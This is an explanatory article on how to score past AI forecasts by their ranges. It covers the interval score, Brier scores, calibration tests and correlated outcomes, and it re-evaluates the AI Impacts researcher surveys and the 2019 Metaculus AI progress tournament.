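# Did past AI forecasts contain what actually happened? Scoring surveys, markets and scenarios by their ranges

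## What it means for a forecast to contain the outcome

AI forecasts are predictions of what artificial intelligence (AI) systems will be able to do, by what date, and with what consequences. Researchers answer surveys about when machines will match people at some task. Members of forecasting platforms post probabilities and revise them as news comes in, and traders on prediction markets buy contracts whose price serves as a probability. Tournaments rank or pay forecasters by accuracy. Some writers have built long quantitative models of when very capable AI will arrive, and governments and institutions have drawn up scenarios, which describe several possible futures without choosing one. Enough of these forecasts came due between 2016 and 2026 for people to check them.

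People usually judge a forecast by how far its central guess was from the outcome. If a forecaster said 2030 and the event came in 2027, the error was three years. But many forecasters also stated a range, which needs a separate check because it can contain the outcome even when the central guess is poor, or miss it when the guess is good. The range matters most to anyone preparing for something, because it shows which outcomes they need to plan for. The tools for judging ranges come mainly from statistics, weather forecasting, epidemiology and bank supervision, and almost nothing in them is specific to AI.

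### A close guess and an honest range

Suppose Anna and Ben each predict the best AI system's percentage score on an exam a year from now. Anna guesses 50, with a 90% range of 46 to 54. Ben guesses 40, with a 90% range of 15 to 85. The best system then scores 60.

Anna's guess was off by 10 points and Ben's by 20, so Anna did better by the usual measure. But Anna had given scores above 54 only about a 5% chance, and someone relying on that forecast would not have planned for 60. Ben either knew less about the exam or admitted more uncertainty, and Ben's range contained the outcome.

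One question proves little about either of them, since a 90% range should miss one time in ten and Anna may have been unlucky. Telling bad luck from overconfidence, which psychologists have long documented, takes many ranges from the same source. Coverage is the share of outcomes that fell inside the stated ranges, compared with the share the forecaster promised. If Anna gives 100 ranges at 90% and only 55 contain the outcome, her ranges are much too narrow. If all 100 contain it, they are too wide, which is also an error.

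A 90% range usually runs from the 5th to the 95th percentile of a forecast, with 5% of the probability on each side. If a source publishes the 10th and 90th percentiles instead, they give an 80% range, and a forecaster should expect two outcomes in ten to fall outside it.

### Sharpness, and where in the range the outcome fell

A forecaster who answers "between 0 and 100" to every question about a percentage will never miss, but gives no information. Forecasts should therefore be judged on sharpness, which is how narrow their ranges are, as well as coverage. Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery proposed in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness* (2007) that forecasts should be as sharp as possible, subject to being calibrated, meaning that the stated probabilities agree with what happens.

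Their simulation shows why both coverage and width matter. A computer drew 10,000 numbers, each from a bell curve whose centre changed from one draw to the next. An ideal forecaster knew the centre each time. A "climatological" forecaster ignored it and always gave the same distribution, taken from the long-run record. Two others worked from distorted versions of the truth. All four forecasters' 90% ranges contained the number between 89.5% and 90.7% of the time, so coverage alone could not identify the ideal forecaster. The ideal forecaster's ranges were narrower, with an average width of 3.29, compared with 4.65 for the climatological forecaster.

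The outcome's percentile, which is its position in the forecast distribution, is a finer measure than whether it fell inside or outside the range. If the outcome is at the 99th percentile, the forecaster gave about a 1% chance to anything higher. Outcomes at the 96th and 99.99th percentiles both miss a 90% range, but the first is a narrow miss, while the forecaster had almost ruled out the second.

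Over many questions, outcomes should spread evenly across a well-calibrated forecaster's percentiles, with a tenth of them in each tenth of the distribution. According to Gneiting and colleagues, outcomes that pile up at both ends often indicate ranges that are too narrow, a pile in the middle indicates ranges that are too wide, and a slope towards one end indicates bias. In AI, a forecaster whose misses all lie above the range has probably misjudged the speed of progress, while one who misses on both sides has misjudged how much anyone can know. An even spread doesn't prove that a forecaster is good, since all four forecasters in the simulation produced an even or nearly even one. If a source gives only the 5th and 95th percentiles, we can tell only that a miss fell below the 5th or above the 95th.

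### The interval score

It would be convenient to have one number that reflects both width and misses, and there is a standard one. For a range from $l$ to $u$ at level $1-\alpha$ (so $\alpha = 0.1$ for a 90% range) and an outcome $y$, the interval score is

$$
S(l,u;y)=
\begin{cases}
(u-l)+\frac{2}{\alpha}(l-y) & \text{if } y<l\\
(u-l) & \text{if } l\le y\le u\\
(u-l)+\frac{2}{\alpha}(y-u) & \text{if } y>u
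\end{cases}
$$

Lower is better. The forecaster pays for the width of the range in every case and, after a miss, pays again in proportion to the distance of the miss. For a 90% range each unit of distance costs 20. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, trace the idea back to work by Dunsmore and by Winkler around 1970. (They write the score as a reward, with a minus sign in front; most of the newer literature treats scores as penalties, as *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025) notes.)

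In the exam example Anna scores 8 + 20 × 6 = 128 and Ben scores 70, so Ben does better even though Anna's central guess was better. The gap can be much larger. In June 2022 an AI system reached 50.3% on MATH, a test of contest mathematics problems. An invented 90% range of 8% to 18% has a width of 10 and misses that outcome by 32.3, so it scores 10 + 20 × 32.3 = 656. A range of 5% to 60% would have contained the outcome and scored 55.

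The wide range doesn't always score better. If the outcome had been 12, the narrow range would have scored 10 and the wide one 55, where lower is better. Suppose the wide range never misses, and the narrow one either contains the outcome or misses it by 32.3 points. The narrow range then scores better on average if it misses less than about one time in fourteen.

The penalty of 2/α gives forecasters a reason to report the range they believe. If a forecaster raises the top of a 90% range, for which 2/α is 20, by one small step, the step always adds its own length to the width, but it cuts the penalty by 20 times its length when the outcome lies above the top. Raising the top therefore lowers the expected score as long as the chance of such an outcome exceeds one in twenty, so a forecaster who wants the lowest expected score stops at the 95th percentile of what they believe. The same argument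 puts the bottom at the 5th percentile. Statisticians call such a score proper, meaning that nobody can expect to gain by stating something other than their real opinion.

The argument works for ranges with equal tails. Brehmer and Gneiting (2020), in *Scoring Interval Forecasts*, proved that no comparable score exists under realistic conditions for the shortest range holding 90% of the probability. The two kinds of range are the same for a symmetrical forecast but differ for an arrival date with a long tail into the future, so it helps to know which kind the forecaster meant.

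The interval score can identify bad ranges even when their coverage and width both look fine. Gneiting and Raftery compared three ways of making 95% ranges for a simulated series that was calm at some times and volatile at others, with 100,000 forecasts from each. All three covered about 95% of outcomes. One method had the narrowest ranges, averaging 3.79, because it shrank them to a single point when uncertainty was greatest. It scored 10.64, worse than the standard method's 9.55 (lower is better), even though the standard method's ranges were wider, averaging 4.00.

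The score is in the units of the question, so a score in years can't be meaningfully averaged with one in percentage points. For this reason, *Evolving with Open Worlds* (2026), a paper on automated forecasting, compares systems only within each question. Even when all the scores share a unit, a few questions can dominate the average. Bracher, Ray and colleagues (2020) warn in *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format* that this can happen with longer horizons, where scores vary more, and they suggest looking at each horizon separately. Quantities that grow by multiples, such as computing power, are better scored on a logarithmic scale. By Brehmer and Gneiting's general result, the score stays proper after this change, but its values differ. In natural logarithms, the 656 and the 55 above become about 21.4 and 2.5.

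For most practical uses, it seems right to penalise a forecast more the further the outcome falls outside its range, rather than treat all misses alike. Bracher and colleagues compare two invented forecasts of the hospital beds needed on a day when the true figure turns out to be 190. One centres on 60 with a 95th percentile of 118, the other on 80 with a 95th percentile of 128. The logarithmic score, which depends only on the probability given to the exact outcome, slightly favours the lower forecast, because it was more spread out and so gave 190 a little more probability. A version of the interval score that averages over many ranges favours the higher forecast, 87.8 to 103.9 (lower is better). Bracher and colleagues argue that the hospital would have prepared better with the higher forecast, but they grant that the logarithmic score may be the better choice where a single badly wrong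 forecast would do serious harm.

### Yes-or-no questions

Many AI forecasts give a single probability that something will happen by a certain date, so there is no range for the outcome to fall into. The usual measure for these is the Brier score, which is $(p-y)^2$ averaged over the questions, where $p$ is the stated probability and $y$ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is again better. According to the forecasting platform Metaculus, somebody who knows every answer scores 0, somebody who always says 50% scores 0.25, and somebody who picks probabilities at random scores 0.33 on average. An honest forecaster can still score near 0.25 if the questions are close to coin flips, so a mediocre score may only mean that the questions were hard.

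An average Brier score, where lower is better, may also hide skill at the questions people care about most. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of 50 coin-flip questions mixed with 50 about rare events that happen 5% of the time. A forecaster who predicts every rare event correctly but has no insight into the coin flips scores 0.125. Another who is moderately good at the coin flips but has no insight into the rare events scores about 0.1, and so ranks higher, even though the first is more useful to anyone worried about rare disasters.

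Calibration alone doesn't show that a forecast is useful, just as coverage alone doesn't for ranges. In another of their examples, 100 cardinals enter a conclave and one becomes pope. Giving each cardinal a 1% chance is perfectly calibrated but useless. A forecaster who gives 10% to each of five front-runners, including the eventual winner, and 0.5% to everyone else is worse calibrated but more helpful. In this case the Brier score correctly favors the informed forecast, which scores 0.0085 against 0.0099 for the uniform one (lower is better).

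### How many misses are too many

A well-calibrated forecaster who gives 20 independent 90% ranges should expect two misses. The number of misses follows the binomial distribution, so the chance of exactly $k$ misses is $\binom{20}{k}\,0.1^k\,0.9^{20-k}$. Summing this from $k=5$ to $k=20$ gives a probability of about 4% for five or more misses, so a reader who sees five can reasonably doubt the ranges.

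The test is weaker in the other direction, as the last two columns of the table make clear.

| Reject the ranges at | Chance of rejecting honest 90% ranges | Chance of passing ranges that really hold 80% of the time | Chance of passing ranges that really hold 60% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 or more misses | 32% | 21% | 0.4% |
| 4 or more misses | 13% | 41% | 2% |
| 5 or more misses | 4% | 63% | 5% |
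| 6 or more misses | 1% | 80% | 13% |

Twenty forecasts are enough to detect gross overconfidence but not the ordinary kind, where ranges stated as 90% contain the outcome 80% of the time. Such ranges pass the five-miss test more often than not. With only four well-calibrated 90% ranges, the probability of two or more misses is about 5%, but with so few ranges, a single bad question largely determines the result.

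Bank supervisors face the same problem with much more data. Each day, banks state a loss that they expect to exceed on only 1% of days. Under the Basel Committee's *Guidance on use of the internal models approach*, supervisors count the exceptions, or days when the loss is larger than stated, over 250 days. Up to four exceptions put the bank's model in a green zone, five to nine in an amber zone, and ten or more in a red zone. The Committee uses zones because no single cut-off reliably separates accurate models from inaccurate ones. Rejecting models at five exceptions would reject 10.8% of accurate models and still pass 43.9% of models whose true coverage was 98% rather than 99%. The record of AI forecasts has far fewer than 250 independent trials, so most verdicts on it should be treated as inconclusive.

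### Questions that share a cause

That test relies heavily on the outcomes being independent. Paleka and colleagues describe a forecaster in September 2024 answering many questions about American policy in 2025. Nearly all the answers depend on who wins the presidential election. A forecaster who assumes one winner will do very well on the whole set half the time and very badly the other half, and either way the score reflects roughly one guess. For the same reason, *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (2026) lists independent outcomes among the main qualities of a good question set.

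AI questions are especially likely to be correlated, because one advance in training methods can raise scores on a dozen benchmarks (fixed tests for AI systems) in the same few months. Suppose 20 questions fall into four independent groups of five, and within each group the ranges either all contain their outcomes or all miss. Each range still has a 90% chance of containing its outcome, but one failed group now produces five misses. The chance of at least one failed group is 1 − 0.9⁴, or 34%. If all 20 questions were independent, the chance of five or more misses would be only about one in 23.

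For milder cases, a rule of thumb estimates how many independent questions a set is worth. It divides the number of questions by $1+(m-1)\rho$, where $m$ is the number of questions in each group and $\rho$ measures how strongly the outcomes within a group move together, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely). Twenty questions in groups of five with $\rho = 0.5$ are worth about seven independent ones. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026), which applies the formula to safety tests of AI models, shows that even with $\rho = 0.1$, a sample in groups of 25 keeps only 29% of its nominal size. The formula is an approximation, and nobody has a good estimate of $\rho$ for AI forecasts, so it is sensible to count the likely causes of the misses as well as the misses themselves.

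A large crowd doesn't help with this. If a thousand people forecast the same benchmark and all of them miss, there is still only one outcome.

### Forecasts that have not come due

"When will it happen?" is the most common question about AI and the most awkward to score, because for many milestones the answer is still "not yet". Part of such a forecast is testable all the same. Say a forecaster gave a 10% chance that some milestone would arrive by 2025, 50% by 2035 and 90% by 2070. If it arrived in 2024, that is an early miss. If 2070 passes without it, that is a late miss. An arrival in 2026 falls inside the range. And if by the end of 2026 nothing has happened, the forecaster has got past the early test and has 44 years to go before anybody can apply the late one. (Some forecasters give less than 90% to the milestone ever arriving. They have no 90% date, and a late miss is impossible.)

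A long-range forecast can miss within a few years if the event happens before its range begins, but an event that comes too late can't be counted as a miss until the range ends, decades from now. Nearly all the misses in a review written today will therefore be events that happened earlier than forecast, even if forecasters erred equally in both directions, unless the review also includes forecasts whose 90% dates have passed.

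A worse distortion comes from scoring only the milestones that have arrived. Paleka and colleagues found the question "Will Sudan experience a civil war before 2036?" in a set of questions that had resolved by January 2024, when only a yes could have been confirmed. Their remedy is to keep a question only if every possible answer could have been confirmed by the time of scoring. For AI milestones, this means taking every forecast whose 10% date has passed, whether or not the event has occurred, and counting how many events came before that date, which should be about one in ten if the forecasts are well calibrated.

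We can use the other forecasts too, by adding up the probabilities a forecaster gave to each milestone happening by today. If the probabilities for 30 milestones add up to 6 and 12 have happened, the forecaster underestimated the pace of progress, though the same caution about shared causes applies.

### Why a survey's spread is not a stated range

Surveys often report a spread of answers that looks like a forecast range but only measures how much respondents disagree. If half of them name a year between 2035 and 2060, those dates don't show how sure any respondent is. A hundred researchers could all answer 2045 while each thought anything from 2030 to 2100 was possible. The spread would be zero, even though an arrival in 2050 would surprise none of them.

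Pooling everyone's full forecasts gives a single distribution whose variance is the average of the individual variances plus the variance of the central guesses. For example, if two people centre their forecasts on 2040 and 2060, each with a standard deviation of 15 years, their central guesses have a standard deviation of 10 years, while the pooled forecast has one of about 18. The spread of central guesses measures only the disagreement between people and leaves out each person's own uncertainty.

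Forecasts can differ from one another by less than they miss the outcome. Weather forecasters run a model several times from slightly different starting conditions and look at how far the runs differ. Gneiting and Raftery examined 16,015 records of two-day forecasts of air pressure over the Pacific Northwest, each made from five runs. The runs typically differed from their mean by 2.13 millibars, while the mean was typically off by 3.30, about one and a half times as much. Gneiting and Raftery consider this normal, since the runs reflect only some of the sources of error. Researchers who read the same papers and attend the same conferences have at least as much in common as five runs of a weather model, though we can't assume the same ratio applies to them.

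Survey organisers can get a proper range by asking each respondent for one, such as the years by which they see a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of an event. They can then combine the answers into a single aggregate forecast by taking the median at each level. An outcome outside the aggregate's range counts against that forecast, whereas one outside the spread of respondents' central guesses shows only that most of them erred in the same direction.

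### Three tests for a set of scenarios

Scenarios usually come without probabilities, so coverage and the interval score do not apply. Scenario writers often say their work only widens the reader's view of what could happen and does not predict anything. That is also a claim about range, and three tests can check it.

The span test checks each variable separately. Suppose a set of scenarios describes how fast AI improves, how many firms lead the field and how strictly governments regulate it. The test checks whether the actual speed fell between the slowest and fastest scenarios, then does the same for the number of leading firms and the strictness of regulation.

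A set of scenarios passes the match test if at least one of them had the combination that occurred. A set might contain one scenario with fast progress and strict rules and another with slow progress and loose rules. If progress is fast and rules are loose, the set includes both outcomes but neither scenario combines them, and somebody who planned for each scenario would have no plan for what happened. Passing this test is much harder than covering each variable separately. Even with well-calibrated 90% ranges on five unrelated variables, all five ranges contain the outcome only 59% of the time. Epidemiologists face a related difficulty with forecasts for successive weeks, and Bracher and colleagues mention the option of judging such a series as a single path.

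A set of scenarios passes the narrowness test if it could have failed to match the outcome. Many planners pick two uncertain variables, give each a high and a low value, and write one scenario for each of the four combinations. If "high" and "low" together cover every possible value, one scenario is bound to match, so a match is no evidence of foresight. Three variables with three levels each allow 27 combinations, and four scenarios would have only a 15% chance of including the right one if all were equally likely, so a match would be some evidence. Real scenarios are seldom this tidy, and the best check is to try to name an outcome that informed people thought plausible when the set was published but that none of its scenarios allows. If nobody can name one, the set's success on the other two tests carries no information.

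## The surveys of AI researchers, 2016 to 2024

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. Each time, it asked people who had recently published at leading conferences when AI would be able to do various things, using almost the same questions. The 2016 answers are more than ten years old, so many of them can now be checked.

### Who answered, and how they stated their ranges

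*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports the 2016 survey, which went to 1,634 authors from two leading machine-learning conferences and received 352 replies (21%). The 2022 survey received 738 replies from authors at the same two conferences. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the 2023 survey, which expanded to six publication venues and received 2,778 replies (15%). *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* (AI Impacts, 2026) covers the latest survey, conducted in December 2024 and published in September 2026.

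People with strong views may be more likely to answer, so the organisers kept the invitation vague and, in 2023, paid respondents. But according to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods, researchers with a first degree from Asia were 84% as likely as average to reply in 2023, and those who did reply expected human-level AI sooner than other respondents. A representative sample would probably have given slightly earlier dates.

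Respondents gave a three-point forecast for each milestone they were shown. Half gave the number of years until AI would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of managing the task. The other half gave the probability that AI would manage it within fixed periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years. The organisers fitted a gamma distribution, a smooth curve that starts at the present and has a long tail into the future, to each person's three points and then averaged the curves. The resulting range therefore includes each respondent's own uncertainty as well as the differences between their central guesses. But the bars in the published charts run only from the 25% date to the 75% date, so half of all outcomes should fall outside them.

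The 2016 survey covered 32 narrow tasks, with 24 to 52 people answering for each. It also included a question about "high-level machine intelligence" (here, human-level AI), which arrives when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

### Levermore's scoring of the 32 tasks

Levermore (2023), in *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 "Expert Survey on Progress in AI"*, took the median 10%, 50% and 90% dates for the 32 tasks and judged which tasks AI had managed by February 2023. Levermore counted 10, with a 90% range of 7 to 15 because several cases were debatable. The researchers' probabilities for that date added up to about 9. Levermore estimated that sum by eye, and drawing straight lines between the dates for each task gives 9.2.

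For the Brier score, Levermore rounded each forecast down to the last level whose date had passed. If a task's 10% date had passed and its 50% date had not, the forecast counted as 10%. Tasks that had not even reached their 10% date also counted as 10%. That put 24 tasks at 10%, seven at 50% and one at 90%. AI had done six of the 24, three of the seven, and the last one, so the score is

$$
\frac{6\times 0.81+18\times 0.01+7\times 0.25+1\times 0.01}{32}=\frac{6.80}{32}\approx 0.21 .
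$$

Levermore's article gives a score of 0.21 in one version and 0.19 in another, but the published table does not support 0.19. Levermore worried that the rounding was unfair to the researchers, but it seems to have made little difference, since the straight-line probabilities score 0.22.

Giving every task a 50% chance scores 0.25, so 0.21 is only a modest success. Giving every task 31%, the share that AI turned out to have done, would also have scored 0.21, though nobody could have known that share in 2016. The researchers did have some idea of the order in which AI would master the tasks. When Levermore shuffled the forecasts among the tasks once, the score rose to 0.31. The average over all possible shuffles is lower, at 0.27, but still worse than the score of the real forecasts.

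Levermore also tested whether the researchers had misjudged the overall speed of progress, by making every wait 1.5 times longer or 1.5 times shorter. The published scores for these variants lie between 0.26 and 0.29, but they differ between the two versions and between the summary and the text. Applying the stated rounding rule to the table gives 0.24 for the longer waits and 0.25 for the shorter ones. Both are worse than 0.21, which still supports Levermore's conclusion that the researchers had the general speed about right, though less strongly than the published scores do.

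Levermore found that AI had progressed faster than expected in text and code, and more slowly in games and robotics. The six tasks AI had done despite a rounded forecast of 10% included writing simple Python programs, transcribing speech and answering open-ended questions. The four it had not done despite a forecast of 50% were three video-game tasks and folding laundry.

### Why "feasible" is hard to judge

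All these verdicts depend on the meaning of "feasible". AI Impacts asked when a task would be feasible, meaning that one of the best-resourced labs could do it within a year if it chose to. Nobody can observe that directly, since labs do not attempt everything they could do. Levermore instead looked for public demonstrations and allowed for the one-year lag by treating anything done by February 2023 as feasible about a year earlier. This method probably undercounts feasible tasks, because a lab may not have announced a capability or may not have tried a task it could do, such as playing Angry Birds at champion level.

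People can disagree about whether AI has done a task even when the results are public. In 2020 DeepMind's Agent57 beat the standard human benchmark on all 57 games in the usual Atari test suite, yet Levermore marked "beat professionals at all Atari games" as not done. Levermore also marked high-school essays as not done, two weeks before OpenAI released GPT-4. The survey's organisers avoided this problem in 2023 by asking about all 32 old tasks again, whether or not they thought AI had already done them.

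### The ranges after ten years

Levermore's article appears to be the only published scoring of these tasks, and it did not test the ranges. By June 2026, ten years after the survey, the 90% dates had passed for nine of the 32 tasks, and the 10% dates had passed for all but one. If the ranges were well calibrated, AI should still have been unable to do about one of those nine tasks, and it should have achieved about three of the 31 before their 10% dates.

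The table shows the nine tasks whose 90% dates have passed, followed by the four whose 10% dates fell in 2026 or later. The years come from Levermore's table, counted from mid-2016 with half-years rounded down. The verdicts on anything after February 2023 are not Levermore's, and some are open to dispute.

| Task | 10% | 50% | 90% | Position by June 2026 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win the World Series of Poker | 2017 | 2019 | 2021 | Done by 2023 | Not late |
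| Group unfamiliar objects into classes | 2018 | 2020 | 2022 | Done by 2023 | Not late |
| Beat the best players at Angry Birds | 2018 | 2020 | 2022 | No clear demonstration | Late |
| Sort lists far longer than any in training | 2019 | 2021 | 2026 | Done by 2023 | Not late |
| Answer simple factual questions better than an expert | 2019 | 2021 | 2026 | Done by 2023 | Not late |
| Handle phone banking as well as a person | 2019 | 2022 | 2026 | Probably done since 2023 | Not late |
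| Beat the best StarCraft 2 players from video alone | 2018 | 2021 | 2026 | No clear demonstration | Late |
| Beat novices at half of Atari games after 20 minutes' play | 2018 | 2021 | 2026 | No clear demonstration | Late |
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop employee | 2018 | 2021 | 2026 | No clear demonstration at that speed | Late |
| Translate a newly found language from one bilingual text | 2026 | 2036 | 2066 | Disputable | Not clearly early |
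| Write a bestseller | 2026 | 2046 | 2066 | Disputable | Not clearly early |
| Routinely find and prove publishable theorems | 2026 | 2066 | 2106 | Borderline | Close to its 10% date |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam mathematics contest | 2031 | 2051 | 2071 | Done in 2025 | Early |

On this strict reading, four of the nine tasks came late. If the tasks were independent and the ranges well calibrated, four or more would come late less than 1% of the time. But three of the four are video games, which the leading labs largely stopped treating as a goal after 2019. That year, DeepMind's AlphaStar ranked above 99.8% of active StarCraft 2 players. It didn't consistently beat the very best players or play from raw video, and DeepMind then turned to other work. These three misses may reflect a single misjudgement about what labs would choose to work on, a question respondents had been told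 to ignore.

The forecasts look more accurate if "feasible" is read more literally. A lab with the resources of 2026 could quite possibly have built a champion at any of the three games within a year. If so, only the laundry forecast is a likely miss, and one late miss in nine is about what we should expect from the ranges.

One milestone clearly came earlier than the forecast range. In 2016, researchers gave AI only a 10% chance of matching the best entrants by 2031 in the Putnam, a math contest for undergraduates whose problems defeat most of them. In November 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that one of its models had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 paper, on which the best human scored 90. It is less clear whether the theorem-proving forecast also missed. AI solved hundreds of open problems in the months up to October 2026, which suggests that a lab could have completed the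 theorem-proving task by the 10% date, but the task also requires the AI to come up with the theorems itself.

Levermore's table shows whether AI had done each task by 2023 but not when, so a few of the ten it had done may also have come early. Poker is the most likely case. The program Libratus beat four professionals at two-player poker in January 2017, before the 10% date. But the main event of the World Series of Poker has many players at a table, and Pluribus, the first program to beat professionals at a table of six, appeared in July 2019, almost exactly on the 50% date.

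The surveys had between one and a handful of early misses, and well-calibrated ranges would have produced about three. Researchers in 2016 were too cautious about mathematics but, if anything, too hopeful about games and robots, so this record doesn't support the view that they were generally too cautious.

### Two ways of asking the same question

The dates in the table come only from the half of respondents who named years for fixed probabilities. The other half, who gave probabilities for fixed periods, tended to give later forecasts. In 2016, respondents asked how long it would take for human-level AI to have a 50% chance of arriving gave a median of 40 years. Those asked for the chance of its arriving within 40 years gave a median of 30%. If the answers reflected a settled opinion, the second group's median would have been 50%.

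The same thing happened with some of the narrow tasks. Respondents put a 50% chance on AI composing a Top 40 song within 10 years, but those whom AI Impacts asked for the probability within 10 years gave a median of 27.5%. Levermore checked ten tasks and found that the probability question gave later forecasts for five, the same forecast for three and earlier forecasts for two.

The two versions of the question still produced different forecasts in 2023, when the 50% date for human-level AI was 17 years away on one version and 34 years away on the other. Grace and colleagues do not know which version is more accurate, so they weight them equally. This is reasonable, but it means that a published range depends partly on the organisers' choice of weights. In Levermore's table, for example, 28 of the 32 tasks have a 50% date within ten years of the survey. In Grace and colleagues' combined forecasts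 for the same tasks, only 20 do, although part of that difference comes from averaging whole curves instead of taking medians.

The choice hardly affects the four late misses. Their 50% dates were 3 to 6.6 years after the survey in the combined forecasts and 4 to 5.5 years after it in Levermore's table.

### How far the dates for human-level AI moved

AI Impacts also asked some respondents about a closely related event, the "full automation of labour", when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. The aggregate forecasts for both events were as follows.

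| Survey | Human-level AI, 10% chance | Human-level AI, 50% chance | Full automation of labour, 10% chance | Full automation of labour, 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2025 | 2061 | 2036 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 2029 | 2060 | 2050 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2027 | 2047 | 2037 | 2116 |

Only one of these dates has passed. The 2016 forecast gave a 10% chance of human-level AI by 2025, and it had not arrived by then. A well-calibrated forecast would give this result 90% of the time, so the result is consistent with the forecast but is only weak evidence that it was accurate.

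The 50% date for human-level AI moved one year earlier between 2016 and 2022, then 13 years earlier between the summer of 2022 and October 2023. The 50% dates for the 32 narrow tasks included in both the 2022 and 2023 surveys moved only one year earlier on average, with 21 moving earlier and 11 later.

The 2023 survey gave human-level AI a 50% chance of arriving by 2047, a date well inside the 2022 survey's range. A straight line between the 2022 survey's 10% and 50% dates gives about a 33% chance by the same year. The 13-year jump is therefore some evidence, but not proof, that the 2022 range was too narrow.

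An honest forecaster's probability should also move only a limited amount over time. Someone who expects to raise a probability next year ought to raise it now, so the direction of future changes should be unpredictable. If the forecaster starts at $p$ and keeps revising until the answer is known, the squared changes therefore add up, on average, to $p(1-p)$. For $p=0.33$, that total is 0.22. The step from 0.33 to 0.50 accounts for 0.17² = 0.029, or about 13% of the total, in little more than one of the 25 years to 2047, whereas an even pace would be 4% a year. The change was fast but not alarming, since ChatGPT and GPT-4 both came out between the two surveys. Several more jumps of this size in the same direction would be hard to reconcile with the 2022 range.

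The gap between the two questions is harder to excuse. If machines can do every task better than people, they can presumably do every job, yet the 50% dates in 2023 were 69 years apart. Researchers gave human-level AI a 50% chance by 2047 and, by the same straight-line method, full automation of labour about 15%. If the two events are the same, at least one of these forecasts must be badly wrong. Grace and colleagues offer several possible explanations. The labour question came after questions about specific occupations such as surgeon and truck driver, which may have brought obstacles to mind. Only the question about human-level AI included the assumption that science continues without major disruption. Respondents may also have been thinking of when employers would adopt the machines, although they were told not to.

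The AI Impacts surveys give little support to the common suspicion that forecasters always place human-level AI about the same number of years away. The wait until the 50% date fell from 45 years in 2016 to 38 in 2022 and 24 in 2023, as researchers changed their minds about the date. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, does describe evidence from a small dataset that forecasters tend to place human-level AI 15 to 25 years away whenever they are asked.

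### The open mathematics problem

In 2023 respondents expected AI to have an even chance by 2050 of solving a long-standing open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. In the December 2024 round the median was about 2054, according to Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Todd adds that AI seems to have solved a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026, less than two years after the survey, though formal validation could take several years.

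If the solution stands, the central guess was about 28 years too late. The outcome also fell outside the range if it came before the forecast's 10% date, which Todd does not give. A rough estimate can be made by assuming that the forecast implied the same chance of a solution in each year the problem remained open. With a median of about 30 years, the 10% date would then be in mid-2029, and the chance of a solution by September 2026 would be about 4%.

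Assuming a constant yearly chance seems fair, because the 2023 forecast for human-level AI followed that pattern almost exactly. Its 10% date was 4 years away and its 50% date 24 years away, and a constant yearly chance with the same median would have put the 10% date 3.6 years away. So the solution came before the 2024 respondents' 10% date, unless they were much more open to an early surprise in mathematics. This miss and the early miss on the Putnam contest probably have the same cause, AI's rapid improvement at mathematical reasoning, so they should not count as independent failures.

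## Metaculus and other prediction markets on AI

Survey respondents answer once, but members of a forecasting platform can revise their forecasts until a question closes. Platform forecasts should therefore adjust sooner when AI progress speeds up. Revision also makes the platforms' record harder to judge, because the forecast a week before an event may be very different from the forecast a year before.

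### How platforms and markets produce a range

Metaculus' *Me-calculus* (December 2016) introduced questions about numbers and dates, which members answer with a probability distribution instead of a single probability. Each member can combine up to five bell-shaped curves and choose the weight of each. If the question's scale has an open end, members can also put some probability beyond it. The score depends on how much probability the member placed at the actual answer, so a narrow distribution gains more points when it is right and loses more when it is wrong. According to Metaculus' *Scores FAQ*, the platform adds a thin, even layer of probability to every distribution, which limits how many points a member can lose on a complete miss.

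Metaculus then combines the forecasts into a "Community Prediction". For a yes-or-no question, this is the median of members' forecasts, weighted toward recent ones. For a number or date, it is a weighted combination of their distributions. The site usually shows the median and the 25th and 75th percentiles, so its published range is only a 50% range.

On a prediction market, people trade contracts instead of stating probabilities. Manifold uses play money, while Polymarket and Kalshi use real money. A contract pays a dollar if the event happens, so a price of 30 cents implies a probability of about 30%, and anyone who thinks the price is wrong can profit by correcting it. One contract gives only one probability, but several with different deadlines give a rough distribution. In June 2026, for instance, Solflare's *When will the next Millennium Prize be awarded?* listed Kalshi contracts on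 the million-dollar prizes that the Clay Mathematics Institute offers for solving famous problems. The prices implied a 13% chance of an award before 2028, 33% before 2029, 38% before 2030 and 58% before 2035. That puts the 25th percentile in 2028, the median between 2030 and 2034, and the 75th percentile in 2035 or later, beyond the last deadline.

### The tournament of 2019

Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, commissioned 111 questions on AI progress from Metaculus in 2019, with prize money for the forecasters. Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, analysed the 69 questions that had clear answers by June 2023. Prieto used the forecast standing when each question closed. This was the "Metaculus Prediction", an aggregate that gave more weight to members with good records and made the combined forecast more confident. (Metaculus retired it in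 November 2024.)

For each question, Prieto calculated the percentile of the forecast at which the outcome fell. Prieto reversed the scale on questions where a lower number meant faster progress, so that a high percentile always meant AI had moved faster than expected. In a standard statistical test of all 69 questions together, the percentiles did not differ significantly from the even spread that well-calibrated forecasts produce.

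When Prieto separated the categories, benchmark results tended to fall toward the high end of the forecasts, so forecasters had underestimated progress. They overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of AI papers. They also slightly overestimated economic indicators, such as the market value of technology companies, but the error was small enough that it could be due to chance.

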